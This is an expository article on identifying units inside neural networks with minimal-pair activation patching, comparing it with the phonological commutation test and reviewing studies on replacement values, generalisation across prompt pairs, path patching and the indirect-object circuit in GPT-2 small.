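# Identifying units of a neural network by minimal-pair interventions, and what the identification presupposes

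## What counts as a unit and what it takes to identify one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network as it processes an input and try to identify the parts that carry out a particular piece of the computation. A common procedure is to run the network on two inputs that differ in a single respect, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. The two inputs form a minimal pair, a term from the study of speech sounds.

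A unit is any internal part of a network that someone proposes as a working piece. It may be a single neuron, a larger component, or a pattern across thousands of neurons. Identifying a unit means having a repeatable procedure for locating and changing it. Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### The parts of a transformer

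A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The computation that turns these tokens into a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. The network's parameters are fixed after training, but its activations, the values its parts take during a forward pass, vary with the input.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer as a stack of layers that all add to a shared running total. At each token position there is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, which starts as an encoding of the token itself. The residual stream is this vector as it passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. If h(k) is the stream after layer k, and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs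 of that layer's attention module and MLP, then

h(k) = h(k−1) + a(k) + m(k)

and so

h(k) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(k) + m(k).

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues treat as roughly a change of scale for any given input. This simplification lets a researcher write the network's state as a list of contributions, one per component. However, the network computes a(k) from h(k−1), so changing an early component also changes what the later ones add.

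The attention heads in an attention module work in parallel and move information between token positions. For every position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream, called the query, the key and the value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another determines a weight, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. When the input is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head gives a high weight to the word after the first "cat", which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

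The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In the original transformer the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the long middle vector are the MLP's neurons.

### Information that no single neuron carries

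Neurons are the obvious candidates for units, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions a neuron that becomes active for images of cats and also for images of cars. The paper points out that if each neuron responded to a single concept, a researcher could understand a network by describing all its neurons and the connections between them.

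The alternative is to look for directions in activation space, the space of all vectors that a given part of the network can hold. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. The encoding of "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Neither number in the sum stands for "dogs". The dot product of the encoding with the "dogs" vector measures how strongly "dogs" is present, and it equals 2.6 × 2.0 + 1.5 × (−0.3) = 4.75. For "dogs" alone, the result would be 4.09. The extra 0.66 comes from "jump", because the two vectors are not at right angles.

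According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions that add up in this way. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation in some settings, and list counterexamples. Some information needs more than one direction. For instance, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, and points on a circle take two numbers to describe. Researchers therefore also look for subspaces, sets of directions that they can measure or alter together while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

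*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests how well subspaces separate content from style, using pictures in which the outline of one object has the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The researchers learned one subspace for content and one for style, then looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in both. Neighbours in the content subspace tended to share the picture's shape, and neighbours in the style subspace its texture. The separation was incomplete, since texture retrieval was accurate in both subspaces.

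Whether individual neurons deserve special attention depends on where they are in the network. ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, so the individual axes of that space matter to the computation, and researchers call these axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no comparable operation, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the computation. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single entry of the residual stream.

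Directions can also outnumber neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. This causes interference of the kind that produced the extra 0.66, but it does little harm if only a few concepts are present at any one time.

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in a toy model in 2022. As Bereska and Gavves describe it, the model compresses a vector x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

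h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with a larger penalty for errors on the more important entries. In one illustration, x has five entries and h has two. As the inputs became sparser, with more entries at zero, the network represented more of the five entries in its two dimensions, at angles to each other.

The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but not that it causes polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues call that explanation a hypothesis, and they cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A simpler possible explanation, which Bereska and Gavves also list, is that the directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. In either case, someone looking for units faces much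 the same practical problem, because the network does not come with its units marked.

### The minimal pair in phonology

Linguists met a similar difficulty with speech. People produce far more distinguishable sounds than a language uses to tell words apart. Dresher's *The Phoneme* gives the example of Pitta-Pitta, an Australian language with at least eight vowel sounds. In an important sense it has only three vowels, because a speaker has only three choices wherever a word needs a vowel. Each of the three is a phoneme, a group of sounds that differ physically but count as the same.

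To decide whether two sounds belong to different phonemes, a linguist replaces one with the other in the same surroundings and checks whether a different word results. This is called the commutation test. Dresher uses the example of "pin" and "bin". English speakers pronounce the p of "pin" with a puff of air, called aspiration. Replacing that sound with b produces a different word, so the two sounds belong to different phonemes. Replacing it with an unaspirated p produces only an odd pronunciation of "pin" or "bin", so the unaspirated p is not an additional phoneme.

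The test requires a speaker who can judge whether two words are the same or different, but not an account of what either word means. Nobody has to define "pin" to learn that p and b contrast, and the sound p has no meaning of its own.

It also leaves several questions open. The plain p in "spin" occurs where neither the aspirated p nor b ever appears, so no pair of words can settle which of them it belongs with. Dresher explains that the answer depends on the analyst's theory. The sound goes with p if voicing distinguishes p from b, but fits better with b if aspiration does. A sound such as "ts" might be one phoneme or a sequence of two, and linguists usually decide by looking at where else it occurs. In 1934 Chao asked whether phonemic analyses have unique solutions, and Dresher answers that this depends heavily on the theoretical framework.

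Linguists later applied minimal pairs to whole sentences to test language models. Futrell (2026) explains in a set of slides that matching the sentences matters because the probability a model gives a sentence reflects its plausibility as well as its grammaticality. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability than the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". When two sentences differ only in the grammatical feature being tested, most of the other influences cancel out. GPT-2 gave "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of the same sentence with "key".

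This is still a test of behaviour, because it compares inputs with outputs. Interpretability researchers also intervene inside the network, copying an activation from the run on one input of the pair into the run on the other. This technique is known as activation patching, and the change in output takes the place of the speaker's judgement. In phonology, a word gives the linguist a fairly natural place to make the exchange, whereas the interpretability researcher has to choose which part of the activations to exchange.

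### Observing an activation and changing it

Researchers can also study a network without intervening on it, by recording its activations for many inputs and training a separate classifier, or probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it.

Millière and Buckner compare probing a network to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples. This would show only that the letters left a recoverable trace, not that the pond represents the word. A powerful probe may likewise recover traces that have no effect on the network's output.

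The researcher has to change the information to find out whether it has an effect. Millière and Buckner rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. A network suits this standard unusually well because a researcher can repeat a forward pass exactly, alter one activation and compare the outputs.

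In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues combined probes with interventions to test whether the language model BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it matches a verb to its subject. They first trained probes to predict whether a word is inside a relative clause, which gave them a set of directions. They then moved the verb's activation to the other side of the probes' dividing line and recorded the agreement errors. If the model uses the boundaries, pushing the activation one way should produce more errors and pushing it the other way should produce fewer, a prediction that the probes alone could not have supported.

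Interventions can also mislead. Enough damage to almost any network will change its output, so a change in output is weak evidence for a hypothesis unless it matches what the hypothesis predicts and a random disturbance of the same size would not produce it.

### Four claims about a unit

When researchers report that they have found a unit, they may be making any of four claims:

- This part affects the behaviour.
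- This part is one unit, rather than several units together or a fragment of one.
- This is the only division of the network that fits the evidence.
- This part represents X.

People often treat these claims as the same, although evidence for one may not be evidence for another. We should judge a method of finding units by which of the claims it supports.

An intervention most directly tests whether a part affects the behaviour, which is not enough to identify that part as a unit. In the "dogs jump" example, setting the first number to zero lowers the measurement for "dogs" from 4.75 to −0.45 and the one for "jump" from 4.26 to 2.70. The first number matters to any later computation that uses either measurement, but it is not the unit for either word. At the other extreme, a researcher who copies the entire residual stream at every position from one run into another will reproduce the first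 run's output completely but learn nothing about the stream's parts.

Researchers need a standard for what counts as one unit. Bereska and Gavves define a basic unit as something that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, but it is harder to say how anyone would check this. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that split activations into many candidate units, but *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that whether these candidates capture the model's "semantic atoms" is not mathematically well defined. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a definition of such atoms and a type of sparse autoencoder that can find them under suitable conditions, and it reports consistent evidence for them across several models. The definition belongs to a framework that assumes representations are sparse and linear, so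 the evidence is less helpful to anyone who doubts that assumption.

Philosophers have a related worry about representational vehicles, the physical or computational items that carry a content. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, observes that researchers treat a pattern of neural activity as real because they find it again in other systems, and argues that it is unclear what measure makes it the same pattern. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, suggests that a single network may contain several kinds of vehicle. If so, there may be no general answer to whether a network's units are neurons or directions.

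A further question is whether an identified unit is unique. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in a language model's residual stream that increases refusals when added and reduces them when removed. Barez and colleagues accept that the direction can steer refusal, but warn that it need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether the field's own criteria guarantee a single explanation for a given behaviour. Chao asked a similar question about phonemes.

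The claim that a part represents X involves meaning, which the commutation test did not require. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a representation one of cats, rather than of dogs or of cat-shaped things. An intervention that changes what a model writes about cats may be compatible with more than one of these interpretations. Millière and Buckner take three conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. The activation must carry information about X, it must influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent X. Meeting the last condition requires cases in which the activation is wrong, such as when it marks a singular noun as plural and leads the model to produce a plural verb.

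*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the well-known examples of candidate units may be unrepresentative, and that many others do not map cleanly onto human concepts. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, hold that researchers can still identify such a unit if they can locate it, reproduce its activation pattern and change it with stable effects. This is harder than it sounds with minimal pairs, because whoever writes the two inputs has usually already decided how they differ.

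## How the choice of paired inputs limits what can be found

To study how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher might write the prompts "The manager" and "The managers". A singular verb such as "is" should be more probable after the first prompt, and a plural verb such as "are" after the second. The researcher can then patch an activation from one run, called the source run, into the other, called the base run.

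Suppose that copying an activation from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager" makes "are" more probable as the next word. The activation then carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the verb. This result does not by itself show that the information is grammatical number, because the prompts may differ in other ways too.

### Matching the two prompts

To patch activations, the researcher needs to know which token positions in the two prompts correspond. This is easy if "manager" and "managers" are one token each. If the plural takes two tokens, every later token shifts by one position.

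Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives an example of paired prompts whose words do not line up: "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". If a researcher copies activations position by position from the second prompt into the first, the activation for "a" replaces the one for "city", and the activation for "city" replaces the one for "in". The output may then change because of this misalignment rather than the negation.

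Factual prompts need to be paired with the same care. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", whose answers are Paris and Rome. They built 145 such pairs, matching the two subjects in each pair by number of tokens, and took all the prompts from an existing dataset so that neither prompt in a pair would be unusual.

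Researchers can also hold the possible answers constant. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of" and adds the same list of permitted answers to both prompts, including France, Italy and "unknown". But this list also puts the correct answer in the prompt, so the model could be selecting a word it has just read as well as recalling a fact.

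### What the two prompts share

Write A(x) for the activation of component A on prompt x, and M(x, a) for the model's output on x when the researcher sets A to the value a. If A has the same activation on both prompts, then A(x′) = A(x), and

M(x, A(x′)) = M(x, A(x)),

which is the model's ordinary output. The swap has no effect, however much the model depends on A.

Matched prompts are used mainly to cancel out the computations that both inputs share. To process "The manager", a model has to detect that the subject is singular, but also that the text is English and that a verb is likely to follow. If the last two computations are the same for "The managers", they cancel out and leave the ones that respond to the difference. The drawback is that this comparison can miss a component that is essential to agreement, if the component does the same thing for singular and plural subjects.

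A different pair can reveal components that another pair misses. Zhang and Nanda showed this with a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output.

Zhang and Nanda first changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. With this pair, they detected only one of the three name movers when they measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. They then kept the second "John" and changed the two names in the opening clause. Almost all the patching variants they tried then detected all three heads. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the first pair traces which name, or which position, holds the answer, while the second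 traces where the model handles the names. They recommend trying several pairs where the task allows it.

### Other sources of replacement values

The replacement activation does not have to come from a matched prompt. Each of the alternatives answers a different question about the component.

| Source of the value | Value given to component A | What would the output be if the component… |
|---|---|---|
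| Matched prompt | A(x′), from the other half of the pair | had processed the other prompt? |
| Gaussian noise | A's activation after the researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of key tokens | had processed a prompt with its key words scrambled? |
| Resampled prompt | A(X′), for a random prompt X′ from the same task | had processed an unrelated example? |
| Dataset mean | the average of A(X′) over many prompts | always gave its average response? |
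| Zero | 0 | added nothing to the residual stream? |
| Optimised constant | the fixed value that does least damage to the output | carried no information about the prompt? |

Setting components to zero can reveal those that do the same work in both halves of a pair, but it will also reveal components that are not specific to agreement. The resulting activations may also be ones that the model never normally produces. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) uses resampled activations for this reason, and treats dataset means as unrealistic too.

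Gaussian noise was a common alternative to matched prompts when Zhang and Nanda wrote in 2023. Meng and colleagues had used it to find where GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, recalls facts. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, copied in activations from a run without noise, and measured how far this restored the right answer. The effect was strongest in the early and middle MLP layers.

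Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with noise and with matched subjects, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with matched subjects. Across several window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high. On the John and Mary task, the two methods also detected different attention heads. However, matched prompts gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda recommended matched prompts because noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data.

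Li and Janson later separated two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information the model depends on, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. Their example is a classifier with two inputs and two possible labels that relies entirely on component A to distinguish the inputs. If A is merely uninformative, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. If A takes the activation that belongs to the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one. In the second case, a researcher would overestimate how much the model's performance depends on A's information.

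Their solution is optimal ablation, which replaces A with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where L measures how far the altered output is from the original and E is the average over prompts from the task. Call this average g(a). Zeros, means and resampled activations are all independent of the particular prompt that the model is processing. Using any of them therefore costs g(a) for some fixed a, or an average of g(a) over several values, and neither can be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Any damage beyond g(a*) must come from spoofing, because the constant a* gives the model no more information about the prompt than the other values do.

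For the median component of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Ranking components by the damage from the constant also gave nearly the same order as ranking them with matched prompts, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero. This supports using the constant when no matched prompt is available. The constant is not a full substitute, because it is fitted to a whole task and cannot show which difference between two prompts a component responds to.

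Li and Janson also repeated the factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, damaging the subject with an optimised constant instead of noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore gave the more diffuse result here, but Zhang and Nanda found that it gave the sharper one in the MLP layers, so the sharpness of a peak is a poor guide to which replacement value to trust.

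### Differences that the researcher did not intend

A pair that differs in one respect for a reader may differ in several for the network. "Managers" is plural, but it is also longer and less common than "manager", and it ends in s. Pairs such as "child" and "children" would help rule out a component that responds only to the final letter.

The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country, age and much else. If swapping an activation between the two inputs changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the activation may represent the city, or it may represent the country, from which later layers derive the capital. A pair of landmarks from two cities in the same country would help distinguish these possibilities.

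Sometimes no edit can keep everything else constant. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) built pairs for 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. Their rules require the writer to change only the smallest unit that expresses the feature and to preserve the meaning of the sentence. These two rules conflict for the passive. To remove it, the writer replaces "is eaten" with "eats", but "The fish is eaten" and "The fish eats" describe different events. To preserve the event, the writer would have to turn "The fish is eaten by the cat" into "The cat eats the fish", which changes the words at most positions.

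### Pure insertion

Brain researchers faced a related problem long before activation patching was used on transformers. In the nineteenth century, Franciscus Donders measured how long people took to give a simple response and how long they took when they also had to make a choice. He treated the difference as the time needed for choosing. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) describes this subtraction method as a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience. Brain imaging studies use it when they subtract the activity recorded during one task from that recorded during a task with one extra step.

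The subtraction assumes pure insertion, meaning that a component can be added without affecting those already there (*Experimental Design*, lecture slides). Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* that this assumption does not hold for the brain.

They tested it with a factorial design, in which each of two processes is present or absent in every combination. Let y(r, n) be the activity of a brain region, where r is 1 if the person recognises an object and n is 1 if the person retrieves a name. Pure insertion requires that

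y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) = y(0, 1) − y(0, 0).

If the two processes do not interact, name retrieval should add the same amount of activity whether or not the person is also recognising an object. It did not in inferotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain. Name retrieval by itself did not activate the region, but it strongly altered the region's response to object recognition. Anyone who had tested name retrieval alone would have concluded that the region was not involved.

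Some pairs for language models avoid much of this difficulty. "The manager" and "The managers" plausibly require the same steps with different values, since the model has to pass the subject's number to the verb in both cases. Other pairs add or remove a step. Wang and colleagues also replaced the three names in the John and Mary prompt with three unrelated ones, such as "Alice and Bob… Carol", which leaves the model no repeated name to find. A researcher who attributes the whole difference to finding the repeated name has to assume that the absence of a repeated name leaves the other steps unchanged.

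Zhang and Nanda's results with noise suggest that this assumption can fail. The name movers depend largely on an earlier group of heads, which help the model avoid the repeated name. When the researchers swapped the repeated name for the other one, restoring the values of these earlier heads brought the preference for the right name back to 1.04, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, restoring the values of the same heads brought the preference back to only 0.49. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also corrupts information that reaches the name movers by other routes.

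A researcher can check for interactions in a language model with four prompts instead of two. "The key to the cabinet", "The keys to the cabinet" and the same two phrases with "cabinets" vary the grammatical number of both nouns. If the effect of patching in the plural subject depends on the number of the second noun, a result from one pair will not hold for the other.

### Behaviours without a close pair

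*Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that some constructions have no close minimal pairs. One example is the comparative correlative, as in "The more papers we write, the more fun we have". The nearest paraphrase, "When we write more papers, we have more fun", has a different structure and length. In earlier work, researchers searched for similar-looking sentences and sorted them by hand, and also reordered words to create sentences without the construction. A classifier could easily tell sentences with the construction from those without it, but reordering changes the word at many positions, so the reordered sentences are of limited use for swapping activations.

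Li and Janson mention a set of directions as another example, since the order of the sentences matters and reversing it misaligns nearly every token. Resampling, which draws the replacement from a random prompt, does not solve this problem. They found that it did relatively little damage on a task where every prompt follows one template, and much more on the John and Mary task, where the sentence structures vary. They conclude that matching tokens is important even when the unmatched words seem irrelevant to the behaviour.

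The need for matched prompts affects which behaviours researchers study. According to Li and Janson, work with such prompts has concentrated on artificial tasks for which suitable pairs are fairly easy to construct. Its findings about the insides of language models may not generalise to behaviours that are harder to put into pairs.

### Whether the result carries over to other pairs

An activation that matters for "The manager" and "The managers" may not matter for other nouns. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of generalisation in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using 67 English grammatical phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are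 rusty".

The researchers recorded each entry of the residual stream at the last token, without swapping activations between the sentences. They selected the 1% of entries whose size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To test for consistency, they split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected entries from each half separately. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their entries, depending on the phenomenon, whereas random selections would share 1%. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%.

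Which word differs within a pair seems to matter little in some cases. Two of the phenomena test whether a determiner and a noun agree in number, as in "this book" and "these books". The pairs for one phenomenon change the noun and the pairs for the other change the determiner, yet the two selections shared 86% of their entries.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then set the selected entries to zero and tested the models on the other half of the pairs. Accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed random entries. The drop ranged from 20.91 points for Gemma to 0.76 for DeepSeek. Accuracy did not fall significantly more for phenomena with more consistent selections, so finding the same entries repeatedly is not evidence that the model relies on them.

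The result also depends on the replacement value. The appendices to the 2025 version of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* report the same test with a mean activation instead of zero. Accuracy fell by 7.88 points for the selected entries and 5.82 for random ones, a gap about a third as large as with zero. The two replacements gave almost identical results in five of the seven models, but in those models the mean was close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing damaged weights, the model's fixed parameters, with their overall mean also had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero, because the mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Similar results with zero and the mean are reassuring only if the two values differ appreciably.

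Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether the entries they had selected for agreement respond specifically to grammar. They made new pairs by swapping a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but not the grammar. The entries selected with these pairs overlapped by 13.33% with those selected for agreement. The researchers conclude that the agreement entries mainly capture grammar, because the entries for different types of agreement overlap more with each other, by 15.26% to 23.17%. However, agreement overlaps by only 5.72% to 8.23% with other grammatical phenomena, which is less than its overlap with the word swaps. The agreement entries may therefore respond partly to a change of word at a particular point in the sentence.

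LinguaLens applies pairs to the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are the entries of a learned dictionary of directions. Jing and colleagues used 50 pairs for each feature and the model Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a latent as on when its activation reached its median level, and calculated two probabilities:

- PS, the probability that the latent is on for the sentence with the feature, given that it is off for the sentence without it
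- PN, the probability that the latent is off for the sentence without the feature, given that it is on for the sentence with it.

The researchers ranked the latents by 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN), which is high only if both probabilities are high. For English syntax, the selected latents scored 0.82 on average. The researchers computed these scores on the same pairs they used to select the latents, so the scores probably overstate how well the latents would do on new pairs.

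Changing the latents gave weaker results. Jing and colleagues raised each selected latent to 10 or removed it by setting it to zero, then asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether the feature had become more or less prominent in the text. Raising the politeness latents succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 32% for random latents, and removing them succeeded in 44%, compared with 20%. Removing the past-tense latents succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 44% for random latents, while for similes removing random latents did slightly better, at 52% against 48%. Jing and colleagues suggest that other latents compensate for the missing one. They may be right, but a latent can separate the sentences in a set of pairs very well and still have little detectable effect when removed.

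How well a result generalises also depends on the size of the proposed unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models, using a fast approximation to patching to identify the most important 10% of components separately for each of 1,000 prompt pairs per task. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of those selected for a pair were selected for at least half of the task's pairs. When they were individual MLP neurons, the median was 3.9%.

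The larger components, heads and blocks, recur partly because the model uses them for almost everything. When Li and Subramani disabled the heads and blocks they had identified for one task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 points more than when they disabled those identified for other tasks. The neurons were much more specific to their task, though most of them changed from one pair to the next.

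## Swapping activations and attributing the effect to a component

Activation patching usually tests one component at a time. In the John and Mary task, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary" as the right answer. In the corrupted prompt, "Mary" replaces the second "John", so the right answer becomes "John". To find out whether a particular attention head affects the choice of name, a researcher takes these steps:

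1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save those activations too.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after the head from this new value.
4. Measure the output of all three runs in the same way.

The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other components of interest.

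For step 4, researchers often use logits, the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised effect of the patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75.

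The patch restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean output completely. Values outside this range are possible. For instance, the value is above 1 if the patched run favours "Mary" more strongly than the clean run does.

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, and its effect is the fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences that is lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after noising a head, the loss is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a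 test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

### Choosing a measure of the output

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are nearly a linear function of the final stream, so a head's effect on the logit difference is roughly the same whatever the other heads contribute. Probabilities are less consistent, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

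Accuracy can miss an effect entirely. If a patch moves the logit difference from −1 to −0.1, it has restored 0.225 of the difference, but the model still prefers the wrong name, so its accuracy does not change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding components and regard accuracy as more suitable for checking a finished hypothesis.

The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise both names equally, such as those that detect that a name should come next. However, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, a patch can score well just by destroying the model's preference for the wrong answer. If a patch made the model indifferent between the two names, the logit difference would be 0, and the normalised effect would be 0.25 in the example above, or 0.5 if the clean and corrupted values were 3 and −3. Looking at the two logits separately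 shows whether the patch raised the logit for "Mary" or only lowered the logit for "John".

### Direct and indirect effects

A head can affect the output both directly and through later heads. Suppose head A directly adds 1 to the logit difference, and a later head B reads A's output and adds another 2. If a researcher switches off A's output, B loses that input, and the logit difference falls by 3, of which 1 is A's direct effect and 2 is its indirect effect through B.

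Interpretability researchers take these terms from causal mediation analysis and apply them from two starting points. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) starts from the change in the prompt and treats the component as the mediator, so the whole effect of an ordinary patch, 3 in this example, counts as indirect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) starts from the head and counts an effect as direct if it reaches the output without passing through another attention head.

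Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the routes. To measure A's direct effect, the researcher changes A's output but holds the other heads at the values they had in the original run. B still adds its 2, so the logit difference falls only by the 1 that A adds directly. To measure the route through B, the researcher changes only what B receives from A and lets the later layers respond as usual, so the logit difference falls by 2.

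Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A and B that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the same signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised this technique into a method for stating and testing which paths carry a behaviour.

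### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias. The same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied how networks handle negation and entailment between words, using swaps of a kind later known as interchange interventions. In 2022, Meng and colleagues ran their noise experiments on factual recall and called the method causal tracing. These three groups were looking for the parts of a model that matter. Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour from input to output, using the task with John and Mary.

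GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 prompts, its logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. They looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output, replacing activations with ones from prompts with three unrelated names.

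Wang and colleagues began by patching the direct path from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero), called the name movers, sharply reduced the logit difference. Since patching does not show what a head does, they tested separately whether these heads copy names. On average, the heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. They then passed the encodings of various names through each head's fixed weights and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

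Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead increased the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers' attention. A head's query determines where it attends, so they patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had notably large effects. When their paths were patched, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John", so these heads normally steer attention away from the repeated name. They are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. They carry two signals, one for which name appears twice and one for where it first appeared. When the researchers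 reversed each signal separately, the position signal had the larger effect.

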